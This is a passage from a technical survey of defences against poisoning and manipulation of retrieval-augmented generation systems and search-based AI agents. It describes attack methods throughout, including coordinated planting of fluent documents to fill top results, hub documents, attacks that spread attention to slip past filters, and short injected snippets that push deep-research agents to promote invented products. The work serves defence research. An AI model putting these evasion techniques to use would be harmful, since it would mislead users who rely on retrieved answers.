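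Li and colleagues define manipulation by the writer's intent. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, but their reranker cannot apply the definition because the researchers labelled every rewrite in the training data as an attack.

The two papers can therefore classify the same edit differently. Both tested rewriting methods from the research that introduced GEO. Yu and colleagues counted four of the nine methods as acceptable style, whereas Li and colleagues treated a rewrite by any of their chosen methods as an attack. An operator has to decide which rewrites count as attacks before choosing a threshold, because that determines whether a demoted page is a success or a false positive.

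## What a detector must know about queries, and when

Most of the tests described so far compare a document with a query, so they need a query to run. An operator who wants to stop a planted document before any user sees it has to test the document without knowing what users will ask.

### Four levels of access

A detector can have access to no queries, a fixed sample of sentinel queries that stands in for real ones, a log of past queries, or the live query a user has just sent. The table shows which level of access each test needs.

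| Queries available | Tests |
|---|---|
| None | Spamicity, keyword redundancy, perplexity, the persuasion score in SCI-Defense |
| Sentinel queries | The trial on about 30 labelled queries that decides whether to use the causal score |
| Stored query logs | Spamicity with each keyword weighted by how often people search for it (an untested suggestion) |
| Live query | Keyword density, query overlap, diversity reranking, the filter that drafts an answer from each document, *SearchInject*, relevance judges, BiRD, the causal score, GEO Defender, the comparison among candidates in SCI-Defense |

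An operator can sometimes manage with less knowledge of the queries. When a document arrives, a program could compute its keyword density or query overlap for a list of guessed questions. It would detect only copies of those questions in the document.

Some tests need sample queries for setup and the live query at run time. *SearchInject* fitted its filter on 655 queries and chose the threshold on another 154, where the filter caught 80.4% of manipulated pages. The paper warns that the false-positive limit set on the sample may not hold for new queries, and the filter slightly exceeded that limit on the test queries.

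A search engine has access at all four levels, although a chatbot may reword a user's query before sending it to the engine. A company that hosts its own RAG system also sees every live query, but it has a record of past queries only if it logs them, and a new system has none.

A vendor that hosts a vector database for other companies may receive each query only as an embedding, because the customer runs the encoder. The vendor could still run BiRD, which needs only similarities, but it could not count shared words. A publisher knows at most which searches brought visitors to its own pages, so it has to make up queries and try them to find out what outranks its articles. An outside auditor can do the same and read the system's answers, but sees the logs only if the operator shares them.

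### On arrival or at retrieval

An ingestion-time check runs once per document and can keep a planted document from ever reaching a user. A retrieval-time check examines only the few documents retrieved for each query and has access to the exact question they are supposed to answer, but it delays every answer and exposes the user's query to the detector.

Xu and colleagues describe defences at retrieval and generation as comparatively mature and those at ingestion as sparse, even though a planted document can stay in the index and affect many users. RAGShield, one of the few ingestion-time defences in their survey, works without a query by comparing the numerical claims in a new document with those in other sources. It is one of the few defences whose designers tested it against attackers who knew how it worked.

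Retrieval-time checks never examine a document that an attacker has pushed out of the results. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, tested this kind of attack by adding ten tokens to a relevant document to make it rank lower, without knowing the user's query, the retriever or the other documents. With a retriever based on the Qwen1.5 language model, the average share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell from 35.8% to 28.5%. Six of the seven retrievers tested showed a clear loss, and the seventh barely changed.

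The attack in *Someone Hid It!* used a language model to guess what people might ask about a document. The attacker used these guesses as a defender uses sentinel queries, and they did not have to match the real questions exactly. A reranker could not restore the hidden documents, since it reorders only what the retriever has found. An ingestion-time check might detect the edit if it compared the page with its previous version.

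### A gate built on sentinel queries

Some documents, called hubs, rank high for many unrelated queries. An attacker who plants one can influence many answers. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) designed a check, or gate, that runs at ingestion to keep hubs out of the index.

For each sentinel query q_j, the program stores a threshold τ_j, the similarity score of the document in tenth place. A new document d would enter that query's top ten if its own similarity to the query were higher. With M sentinel queries, the document's hub score is the share of top tens it would enter:

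$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{sim}(d,q_j)>\tau_j\right]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the score reaches a limit, the gate holds the document for review.

The main test used 100,000 financial and scientific documents and 5,571 sentinels. About 5,000 of the sentinels were queries from the test collections, and 500 were the midpoints of topic clusters in the index, which a program can compute without any queries. Pathak and Sharma set the limit so that the gate would flag 1% of ordinary documents. That limit was 0.0007 of the sentinels, which means appearing in the top ten for about four of them. The 5,571 top tens hold 55,710 places for 100,000 documents, so the average document appears in about 0.56 of them, and the limit is about seven times that.

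The gate caught every planted hub in the main test, even though the attacker targeted queries that were not among the sentinels. When the attacker had to produce actual text instead of an ideal embedding, the gate caught 91% on average. It flagged 1.1% of honest overviews and definitions, but 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of honest documents that ranked for the most queries. The score cannot distinguish natural hubs from planted ones, so the operator would have to check where the flagged documents came from. Scoring and updating the thresholds took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to index a document.

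A document written for one question does not need to rank for many sentinels. A planted page about zinc for colds might reach the top ten for only two or three of the 5,571 sentinels and go undetected. *When Global Gating Is Enough* explicitly excludes attacks on a single query.

### Why an upload can look innocent

In August 2026, the same two researchers addressed the missing case in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026). They argue from four premises that no ingestion-time check can stop a coordinated attack on one question without also rejecting legitimate uploads.

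1. An ingestion-time check has only the documents and the sentinel queries to go on.
2. An attacker can plant a set of documents that each look unremarkable but together fill the top results for one question.
3. A legitimate upload on a niche topic has the same form. It too is a group of similar documents on a subject that few sentinel queries cover.
4. The two differ in which queries go on to retrieve them. Many different questions retrieve the legitimate documents, while hardly anything but the target question retrieves the planted ones. Nobody can observe this before users start asking.

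If all four hold, a check strict enough to stop the attack will also stop the niche upload.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. Against the gate, ten planted documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. They took 9.9 in a live index that used approximate search, as real systems do. The number of planted documents needed does not grow with the size of the index, because they compete only with other documents on the same subject. The gate protected unusual queries least. A single document aimed directly at the target passed for 60.9% of queries far from the usual subjects and 38.4% of those close to them.

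*Coverage Is Not Containment* also tested how the attack affected answers. The planted documents were fluent passages that stated a made-up code as the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the code for 88% of the target questions, and for none without the attack. The model had no conflicting source, because every passage in its context contained the same claim.

Since each document passes by itself, a defender might examine the whole batch. The researchers added two tests that measured how similar the documents in a batch were to one another and how often they ranked for the same sentinel queries. The tests always caught an attacker who planted close copies, but one who varied the documents still got an average of 4.5 of them through the tests and into the top ten. Allowing up to 10% false positives on legitimate batches did not lower that average, and using a fifth as many sentinels roughly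 doubled it.

The 88% result comes from the experiment with only the single-document gate in place. The paper does not report how often the model would have repeated the claim if the batch tests had first removed about half of the planted documents.

### What Proposition 1 proves

To extend the argument beyond the tests they had built, Pathak and Sharma proved a limit on every test that uses only document embeddings and sentinel queries. Let A be the range of batches that an attacker might upload and B the range of legitimate batches. For any such test,

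$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-positive rate}\le \text{TV}(A,B)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event. It is 0 if the two produce the same batches equally often and 1 if they never produce the same batch. If the distance is 0.05, no test with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch more than 6% of attacks.

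The inequality is a standard result that holds for any two sources of data. It rules out a good detector only if the distance is close to zero. The proof does not show that it is, so *Coverage Is Not Containment* relies on an experiment for that.

The researchers trained a classifier on thousands of attack and legitimate batches, using every embedding and sentinel signal they could think of. They measured it by AUC, the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random legitimate batch, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored a perfect 1.00 at distinguishing attacks from batches of documents already in the collection, including those on niche topics that few sentinels covered.

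The classifier failed only against legitimate batches that the researchers had built to match the attack's location. To make each batch, they took real documents on one topic and moved their embeddings to the kind of place where the gate would admit an attack. Against these batches, the classifier's AUC was 0.46. With a threshold that flagged 1% of a mixed stream of legitimate batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the relocated batches.

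The relocated batches are artificial, but they are useful because documents already in the index are a poor stand-in for a new subject. The sentinels include the midpoints of existing topics, so indexed documents tend to be near one, whereas documents on a new subject would not be.

How much the result matters depends on how often such uploads occur. If the classifier flagged almost none of the other legitimate batches, the relocated ones must have made up about a quarter of the stream (1% divided by 3.8%). If only one legitimate upload in 200 were of this kind, an operator could hold every batch from such locations for review and catch nearly every attack, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The burden would fall entirely on people who upload material on new subjects, which may be the material users most need in the index.

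The experiment also cannot show that the distance is near zero, because a classifier that fails to separate two kinds of batch may have missed a real difference. The strongest evidence for a near-zero distance is that the attack also got past the batch tests with five encoders and a second collection. The researchers' single-document gate was fairly lenient with four of the encoders. With the fifth, E5-large, it let through only 9% of single documents, but coordinated attackers still took 9.3 of the top ten places.

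Pathak and Sharma claim in their abstract that the attack defeats "every ingestion-time filter", which goes further than Proposition 1, because the proposition does not cover tests that read a document's text. They tried one such test, a perplexity filter, and it flagged none of the fluent planted documents. They did not try using a language model to look for ten new passages making the same unsupported claim, or comparing documents with other sources as RAGShield does. The proposition also does not cover checks on who uploaded a document, which an operator could run on arrival without any queries.

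### Waiting to see which queries retrieve a document

*Coverage Is Not Containment* proposes a retrieval-time detector based on the fourth premise. It measures what share of a query's top ten results entered the index recently, and how many different queries in the recent log have retrieved the same new documents. It flags a query whose results are mostly new documents that hardly any other query retrieves. The detector therefore needs the live query, a log of recent queries and the date each document entered the index.

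In the test, the researchers attacked 300 questions and added 300 legitimate uploads on new topics. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught all the attacks, while the ingestion-time classifier caught 4.2% of them.

The comparison may favour the detector. The 4.2% comes from a test on relocated batches, which the researchers chose because they were hard for the classifier. The equivalent hard case for the detector is a legitimate upload that only one query retrieves. In the detector's test, 714 ordinary queries retrieved legitimate new material, an average of 2.4 per upload, and the detector passed them. The results do not show separately how the detector handles uploads retrieved by a single query.

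If a news agency uploads twenty reports on an earthquake, people will soon ask about casualties, aftershocks and closed roads. Many different questions then retrieve the same new reports, so the detector should let the reports through. In the first minutes, though, only one person may have asked, and the query log looks the same as it would under an attack. For new material on a rare disease, the log could look that way for months.

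An operator could wait for more queries before deciding, but users would receive the suspicious documents in the meantime. Because the detector only checks recent retrievals periodically, some users may read a planted answer before the detector raises an alarm. Pathak and Sharma designed their ingestion-time gate to avoid this delay.

The paper does not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. It lists four ways such an attacker could weaken the detector: targeting popular questions, spreading the planted material over several questions, adding the material slowly so that it no longer counts as new, and submitting fake queries to imitate public interest.

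The problem with popular questions may be worse than the test suggests, because people word the same question in many ways. In the version of the attack that worked with embeddings directly, planted documents had a similarity of about 0.98 to the target query, when about 0.68 was enough to enter the top ten. Documents that far above the threshold would probably also rank for many rewordings of the question. If the detector counts each rewording as a different query, a successful attack on a popular question will look like widespread interest in a topic.

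### Whether a few passages must stand out

Planted documents that look harmless on arrival may still be detectable when the language model uses them. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker who controls only a few of the retrieved passages has to make them unusually influential, because otherwise the legitimate majority would determine the answer. That influence should then be detectable.

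To estimate it, they use attention weights, numbers inside a language model that control how strongly each part of the input affects the text being written. For each passage, the program adds up the attention that the words of the answer give to the passage's most-attended tokens. It then converts the total into a percentage of the attention given to all k passages:

$$\text{share}(z_t)=100\times\frac{\text{attention to }z_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{attention to }z_i}$$

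The filter calculates the variance of these shares. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and repeats until the variance falls below that limit or it has removed as many passages as the operator allows.

If one of ten passages gets 30% of the model's attention and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is 44 and the filter removes that passage. If it gets 20%, the variance is 11 and every passage stays.

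Choudhary and colleagues first tested the signal by giving a detector two sets of passages for the same question, one of which contained a planted passage that had changed the answer. The detector identified that set 78% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The filter worked well against some attacks. On a set of questions about recent news, planted instructions succeeded 88.2% of the time against Llama 2 without the filter and at most 5.0% with it. When there was no attack, the filter usually lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. Results were less consistent with a small DeepSeek model, where one version of the filter raised PoisonedRAG's success rate from 17.0% to 20.3%.

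The researchers acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that a detectable difference may exist without any practical program being able to find it. When they designed attacks to spread attention more evenly, the success rate rose to as much as 35%, but the attacker needed access to the model and the other passages, and up to about three hours of computation per question. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded 72.3% of the time against the attention-based filter on Natural Questions, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks.

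The attention argument also assumes that most of the retrieved passages are benign. When planted documents fill the top ten and all contain the same claim, each may receive about a tenth of the attention. The variance is then close to zero and the filter removes nothing. In the main experiments, the filter could remove at most one of the ten passages anyway.

*Through the Stealth Lens* and *Coverage Is Not Containment* therefore disagree mainly about whether an attacker can realistically plant and maintain a majority of the results. Choudhary and colleagues consider this impractical, which seems right for a large, well-defended index such as a commercial search engine's. The second paper's assumption is more realistic for a company wiki or a collection of customer reviews, where anyone with an account can add ten short texts.

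Even one planted page can form a majority where honest sources are scarce, as Germain's article on hot-dog eating showed. The filter may also remove an honest passage in that situation, because the model pays unusual attention to a passage if it is the only one containing the correct answer. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two honest passages support the right answer.

RobustRAG depends on an honest majority too. It has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. When Chen and colleagues tested it, FlippedRAG still changed the system's opinion on 40.0% of topics when arguing for a proposal and 46.7% when arguing against. They attribute this to the fact that many words in a slanted passage carry its opinion, whereas a false factual answer usually depends on one term. Their system also read only three documents per question,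 and the attacker altered between three and ten, so altered documents could easily be the majority.

### Rewording the query

An operator who has the live query can also use query paraphrasing, in which a program rewords the question before retrieval, instead of inspecting the documents. "Does zinc shorten a cold?" might become "Can taking zinc help someone recover from a cold sooner?" A document that an attacker has adjusted to the original wording may then rank lower. Paraphrasing needs no log, no sentinel queries and no decision about which documents are suspicious.

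Chen and colleagues measured its effect on the share of topics for which an attack moved the system's opinion to the attacker's side.

| Attack | Without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| PAT | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Disinformation | 40.0% | 20.0% |

Paraphrasing the query weakened FlippedRAG more than PoisonedRAG, which the researchers attribute to PoisonedRAG copying the whole question into its pages. A paraphrase usually keeps the question's main words and meaning, so a page that contains the original question still matches it closely.

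However, the test covered only 30 topics, so FlippedRAG's success fell from 19 topics to 12 and PoisonedRAG's from 17 to 13. When the researchers asked a system with no planted documents the same question twice, the opinion in its answer changed by chance on two or three of the 30 topics, and PoisonedRAG's fall of four topics is not much larger. Elsewhere, the paper gives FlippedRAG's success without a defence as 53.3% in what appears to be the same setting. Using that figure, paraphrasing reduced the success of both attacks by about 13 percentage points.

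The disinformation result is the hardest to explain by wording alone. These passages argued one side of the topic and contained no copied question or optimised text, yet their success fell by half. Paraphrasing the queries may have changed which documents the system retrieved, including honest ones. An operator would therefore need to check that reworded queries still return good results when there is no attack.

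Paraphrasing the user's query would probably do little against the coordinated attack in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. When planted documents score far above the cutoff for the top ten, a paraphrase that keeps the query's meaning is unlikely to push them out. A paraphrase different enough to do so might change the question.

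## What query access costs in privacy

A test that compares documents with a query has to receive the query, so whoever runs the test learns what the user asked. People search for symptoms, debt advice, employment lawyers and unpublished research topics, and a series of queries can identify the person who typed them.

If a hospital runs its own search, applies the overlap rule to the results, and deletes the query after answering, the rule does not reduce privacy. The retriever needs the query anyway, so nobody learns anything they would not have learned without the rule. The rule can reduce privacy if another company runs the test, if the operator stores queries for the detector, or if the retrieval system hides queries from its own server.

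### When detection exposes more

*Illusions of Relevance* found that language-model judges were the best test for pasted queries, but many operators would have to send each query to another company's model to use one. This lets one more company read every question, unless that company already sees them because its model writes the answers.

Sending a query's embedding instead of its text does little to protect privacy. In *PIR-RAG*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) treat the embedding as no less revealing than the query itself. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) includes a defence against vec2text, which reconstructs text from its embedding.

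Storing queries adds a different risk, because a stored query can leak, or someone can demand it, long after the user has the answer. Pathak and Sharma's retrieval-time detector, for example, needs a log of recent queries. It flags queries whose results hardly any other query retrieves, so staff who review its alerts will mostly read unusual questions, which are the most likely to identify a particular person.

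### What queries reveal

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. The New York Times soon identified searcher no. 4417749. *TrackMeNot* (Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum, 2011) concludes from the AOL case that a search history can identify someone even when it contains no explicit identifier.

Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2016), in *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, estimate that three to five revealing queries are enough for a search engine to infer, on the balance of probabilities, that a user is interested in a sensitive topic. They inserted fixed test queries into Google Search sessions and checked whether the adverts changed. The result held for every topic they tested, including health, finance and sexual orientation.

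Questions to chatbots may reveal more than web searches because people make them longer. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people give language models sensitive personal details, and that current models can infer identifying information from very little text.

A detection vendor that receives queries without account names learns less, provided it cannot tell which queries came from the same person. This is hard to guarantee because, as Toubiana and colleagues point out, a keyword repeated in consecutive queries can link them.

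### Why cleaning a log is hard

Removing account numbers from a query log leaves the names, addresses and employers that people type into the search box. Biega, Schmidt and Saha Roy (2020), in *Towards Query Logs for Privacy Studies*, call cleaning query logs "an unsolved research problem" and say that commercial search engines therefore avoid sharing them.

Breaking every link between a user's queries would protect users better, but it would ruin personalised search. Most detectors could still work because they examine one query at a time. Pathak and Sharma's detector would be less effective, because without links an operator could not tell a hundred genuine users from one attacker sending a hundred fake queries.

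In 2014 the search company Yandex released a log with each query term replaced by a meaningless number. Biega and colleagues note that this makes the queries impossible to interpret. A detector could still calculate query overlap from the numbers if the documents were encoded the same way. But anyone who had the documents in both coded and ordinary form could work out the code and read the queries.

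Outside researchers therefore have little real data for testing detectors. One public collection that groups queries by user, from the 2014 TREC Sessions Track, covers 148 users and about 4,500 queries. The shortage matters because a safe overlap threshold depends on what an operator's users type, as the Sung experiments showed. An outsider who shows that a detector works on SciFact still cannot check a company's claim that it works on the company's traffic.

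### Decoy queries

TrackMeNot is a browser extension that mixes fake queries, built from phrases in news feeds, with the user's real ones. The search engine still receives each real query in full, so a query-based test works as before, though the engine also has to run it on the fake queries. The fake queries distort any statistics that a detector takes from the query log, such as how often people search for a word.

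Search engines can often recognise decoy queries. Mac Aonghusa and Leith cite a study that identified 45.3% of TrackMeNot's decoys by comparing them with what was already known about the user. In their own tests, random decoys offered little or no protection over the longer term. Decoys about unrelated commercial topics worked better and protected users on every sensitive topic tested.

Another method joins the real query to the decoys with the word OR and sends them as one query, which can defeat the overlap rule. The terms in the earlier echinacea question had a total weight of 13. If a user joins that question to two decoys of the same weight, a document that copies the whole question has an overlap of only 13/39, or 0.33, which is below even the 0.40 threshold. The search engine could prevent this by splitting the query at each OR and testing the parts separately, which would take about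 three times the work.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read. The processor also signs a certificate that identifies the program, so a user's software can check what is running before sending it anything.

*X-SEARCH* (Ben Mokhtar, Boutet and colleagues, 2017) runs a proxy inside an enclave. The proxy receives the user's query, combines it with decoys drawn at random from other users' past queries, and sends the combination to a search engine. It then removes the decoys' results. Because people really typed the decoy queries, they are harder to recognise than invented ones. With two decoys, users still received more than 80% of the results for their original query.

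An enclave suits manipulation detection because the program inside has both the real query and the results. An operator could add a keyword density or query overlap test to that program unchanged, and the company that owns the machine would not see the query. Ben Mokhtar and colleagues did not test this.

Even if the query's text is hidden, an observer may learn its subject from which parts of the index the program reads. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing an AI system's memory, hides each real search among dummy searches, so the work increases in proportion to the number of dummies. BiRD would add a lot of work in such a system. It makes one search with the user's query and 20 more with the retrieved documents, and those 20 must be hidden too because the documents also reveal the subject. With four dummies for each real search, a single question would require 105 searches.

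*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids the problem by processing every record for every query. However, a model has to write a note on each record, so the method is limited to small databases. Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program. *MemTrust* warns that a flaw in the software inside the enclave could let an attacker take control through a malicious query.

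### Private retrieval

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a user fetch an item from a server without the server learning which item it was. In PIR-RAG, for example, the server sorts its documents into clusters and publishes the midpoint of each. The user's device finds the midpoint nearest to the query, then sends the server an encrypted list with a 1 for that cluster and a 0 for every other. The server multiplies its whole database by the encrypted list, which cancels out every cluster except the chosen one. Only the user's device can decrypt the result. The device then ranks the documents in that cluster.

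Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so it can compare an encrypted query with every document. *GoldenRetriever* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting the top-k documents under encryption took more than 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per query, even for modest collections. Its system instead returns every document whose similarity to the query is above a fixed threshold.

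Nguyen and colleagues reduced the overhead much further with a word-based first stage. Their faster version, PILLAR-Bin, stores a table in which each row lists documents that use a particular word. The user's device privately fetches the rows for the query's words and ranks the listed documents by embedding similarity. PACMANN, the system they compared it with, searches a graph by moving privately from one document to similar ones.

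| System | Collection | Reported time per query |
|---|---|---|
| PIR-RAG | 5,000 documents | 16.84 seconds |
| PACMANN, fastest setting | 8.8 million passages | 0.293 seconds |
| PILLAR-Bin, fastest setting | 8.8 million passages | 0.098 seconds |

The first of the three times comes from a different research group and setup, so it is not directly comparable with the others. PIR-RAG's time includes fetching the text, but its downloads grew to 474 MB per query in a test of larger databases. PILLAR-Bin's time comes from a simulated network and follows a setup stage in which the server sends the public collection to the user's device. That transfer could be a burden for a large collection that changes daily.

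### What private retrieval does to detection

A server that cannot see the query or the results cannot run a query-based test. It also cannot count how many different queries retrieve a new document, so it cannot run Pathak and Sharma's detector. It can still run ingestion-time checks such as spamicity if it can read the documents. *PRAG* (2026) encrypts the documents as well, so their owner would have to test them before uploading.

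The user's device can run some of the tests itself. In PIR-RAG, it receives the full text of a cluster and could check keyword density or query overlap immediately. In PILLAR-Bin, it receives embeddings first, so it can't run word-based tests until it fetches the documents. In GoldenRetriever, the server that runs the language model decrypts the selected documents. That server presumably needs the query to write an answer, so it could run the tests without exposing the query to anyone else.

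Private retrieval also changes which attacks work. GoldenRetriever uses a fixed threshold and does not limit how many documents it returns. Planted documents therefore do not push out legitimate ones as they would in a top-ten list, but there is also no limit on how many planted documents are returned.

PILLAR-Bin may be more vulnerable to keyword stuffing than an ordinary BM25 retriever, because it fills each word's row with the documents that use that word most often. Someone who plants enough pages repeating "echinacea" could fill that row and exclude a legitimate page, unless the page also appears in the row for another query word. The device might rank the stuffed pages lower, but it cannot recover a legitimate page it never received. Longer rows would force the attacker to plant more pages. Nguyen and colleagues tried rows of up to 2,500 documents and found that retrieval quality was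 still improving at that length.

Neither the PIR-RAG experiments nor the main PILLAR experiments included manipulated documents. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) claim to prevent poisoning in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but their system checks whether someone has altered an entry after the administrator approved it, so a false article that was in the approved collection from the start would pass. Their retriever also processes the query unencrypted. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, lists joint protection against poisoning and leakage as an open problem for RAG systems spread across several organisations.

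### Compromises

An operator could keep most of the benefit of query-based detection while exposing less of users' queries. Pathak and Sharma's ingestion-time gate comes closest to a tested compromise. It needs no real users' questions, but it misses attacks on a single question. For manipulation detection, the other compromises below are only proposals, because no paper on the detectors discussed so far reports an experiment on them.

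The query-overlap test could run on the user's phone, because it needs only word counts and a table of document frequencies. A language-model judge would be much harder to run there. But an attacker could install the same software and revise a planted document until it passed.

Biega and colleagues paid 100 people to turn 5,000 questions from public Stack Exchange forums into synthetic search queries. These queries averaged 6.15 words, compared with three or four for ordinary web queries. An overlap rule tested on the longer queries would probably seem safer for honest documents than it is. When three people wrote queries for the same question, any two of their queries shared on average about a third of their combined distinct words. A word-based test that uses one synthetic query could therefore miss a document that copies another person's wording.

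An operator could keep only the total number of searches for each word, because improving spamicity doesn't require knowing who made them. Rare words would still need care, because a total of one may represent a single person's search for a name.

Pathak and Sharma's detector uses only recent queries, so the operator could delete older ones. But a short log contains little evidence about niche subjects, which users may not ask about for several weeks.

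**Differential privacy.** This method adds random noise so that a published result says little about any one person. If D and D′ are two logs that differ by one person's data, then for every set of possible results R,

$$\Pr[\text{result from }D\text{ is in }R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{result from }D'\text{ is in }R]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which is a problem for a detector that depends on small counts. In Pathak and Sharma's test, legitimate uploads on new topics attracted an average of 2.4 different queries each, while a planted set might attract only one. If each person can change a count by at most one, the standard method with ε = 1 adds noise with an average size of 1, close to the difference of 1.4 that the detector has to measure. With ε = 0.1, the average noise is 10, which would hide the difference.

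The noise can also be added to the query's embedding before it leaves the user's device, as in the distance-preserving encryption system mentioned earlier. According to *PRAG*, however, such noise inevitably distorts similarities. BiRD's score depends on those similarities, so its threshold would need new tests. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) found in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* that transforming all embeddings with the same random projection preserved retrieval quality better than earlier differentially private methods. BiRD might work on such embeddings, but their method is designed to protect the stored documents, not users' queries.

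### When inspecting queries protects privacy

Sometimes the documents in a RAG system are private, and the threat comes from the person querying it. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) describes membership-inference attacks, in which someone uses the system's answers to find out whether a particular document is in its database. If the database holds patient records, the attack can reveal that a person is a patient.

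The attacker might supply the first half of a document and ask the system to complete it, or mask some of its words and ask the system to fill them in. A subtler attack uses roughly 30 natural-sounding questions that are hard to answer without the document. In *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) observed that such queries are usually very similar to one document and much less similar to the rest. Their detector, Mirabel, checks queries for this gap in similarity.

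Mirabel takes the query's similarity to each of the n documents, sets aside the highest, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others. It then estimates how high the top score could plausibly be by chance:

$$\tau=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}+\frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$$

The constant c is 2.97 at the paper's 5% significance level. With 10,000 documents, a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.55. If the top document scores 0.80, Mirabel hides it and the system answers from the others. The attacker then gets a similar kind of answer whether or not the document is in the database.

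Mirabel's accuracy against the natural-sounding questions was between 72% and 83% on three collections, while a GPT-4o detector that read only the query did no better than guessing. Mirabel reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing from 34.6 percentage points to 3.4, on average across the collections.

Ordinary users lose some good documents. On NFCorpus, Mirabel caught every attack that asked the system to complete a stored document, but its precision was 76.2%. Half the test queries were these attacks, and the other half mixed ordinary queries with attacks on documents outside the database. Mirabel must have flagged about 31% of that second half, far more than the 5% expected from its significance level. In a separate test on Natural Questions, the share of ordinary queries with the right answer in the top five documents fell from 22.2% to 17.2%. The share of correct answers fell only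 from 27.2% to 25.3%, because other documents often contained the same facts. A differentially private system that added noise to the answers got 3.0% right.

Mirabel needs no log and uses similarity scores the retriever has already calculated. An operator that runs it and deletes each query afterwards learns nothing extra about its users, so the objection that the retriever already sees the query is valid here.

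Mirabel conflicts with private retrieval. This hardly matters for PILLAR, because its documents are public and their presence in the database is no secret. A hospital chatbot that searches patient records, however, has to protect both the records and the questions. If it hides questions from the server, the server can no longer detect someone probing for a particular patient. Running Mirabel on the user's device would not help, because an attacker posing as a user would control that device.

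## What query-based checks cost in availability

In computer security, a system is available if people can use it when they need it. Checks that compare documents with queries can fail to meet this standard in three ways. The defender may have no suitable queries to test with, the check may remove documents that users needed, or the answer may come late or not at all.

### Systems without past queries

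A company launching a RAG system has documents but no query log. It can test live queries for overlap or keyword density from the first day, but it cannot yet set good thresholds, because a safe overlap threshold depends on how long its users' queries are.

The operator can instead plant manipulated documents itself. Gao and colleagues did this for BiRD, the defence that also uses each retrieved document as a search query. They scored PoisonedRAG texts written for MS MARCO questions and used those scores to choose a removal threshold of 2.5. BiRD did no better than no defence against planted instructions, which they had not used to choose the threshold, so their claim that the threshold also worked against those instructions is weak. A new operator could copy the procedure with invented questions, but should also score honest documents to see how many the threshold would remove.

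Pathak and Sharma's retrieval-time detector looks for new documents that few queries retrieve. It would be useless at launch, when every document is new and no query has a history. The operator could mark the starting collection as old, but would then have to trust everything in it.

Established systems face a smaller version of this problem with queries that nobody has asked before, which made up about 15% of Google searches in 2025. A test run on the live query can treat a new query like any other. Sentinel queries help less with new queries, and the gate built on them protected unusual queries least.

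### Agents that split one request into many searches

A deep-research agent breaks a user's question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied three open-source agents on 176 questions. OmniThink retrieved an average of 5.9 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and STORM 28.4. A language model writes the searches, and they vary from run to run, so nobody can list them beforehand.

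The agent's operator sees each search as it happens but has to decide whether to test pages against the user's question or the agent's search. Suppose a user asks how to leave an internet provider without paying a fee, and the agent searches for the provider's contract length. A page that gives the contract length answers the search but not the question, so a mismatch test against the question would wrongly reject it. Testing against the search avoids that error, but the search may be only a few words long, and the overlap rule did the most harm on short queries.

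The chance of an error also grows with the number of pages. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate pages and its errors are independent, a STORM report has about a 25% chance of losing at least one such page. That may not matter unless the lost page was the only source for a claim.

Splitting one request into several searches could also cause errors in Pathak and Sharma's detector. Several of those searches may retrieve the same planted document, which would look in the log like interest from several people. Counting requests instead of searches would fix this, but an outside search engine may have no way to link searches from the same request.

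### Thirteen words on a community page

Unpredictable searches may not protect an agent, because different searches on a topic often return the same Reddit threads and other community pages. Zhang and colleagues found such recurring pages in at least 10 of their 11 topics for every agent. An attacker who cannot write a page for each search can still add a comment to one of these pages without knowing what anyone will ask.

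To test this without changing the live web, the researchers intercepted the agents' search results. For each topic, they added about 13 words to one recurring page's search snippet to promote an invented business or product.

| Agent | Runs that received the changed snippet | Reports naming the invention, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
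| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The widely reported range of 38% to 51% covers only the runs in which the agent received the planted words. The set-up also favoured the attacker somewhat, because the researchers chose each page after seeing what the same agent retrieved, and picked topics where community advice is common. On a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended an invented compound in 10% of all reports.

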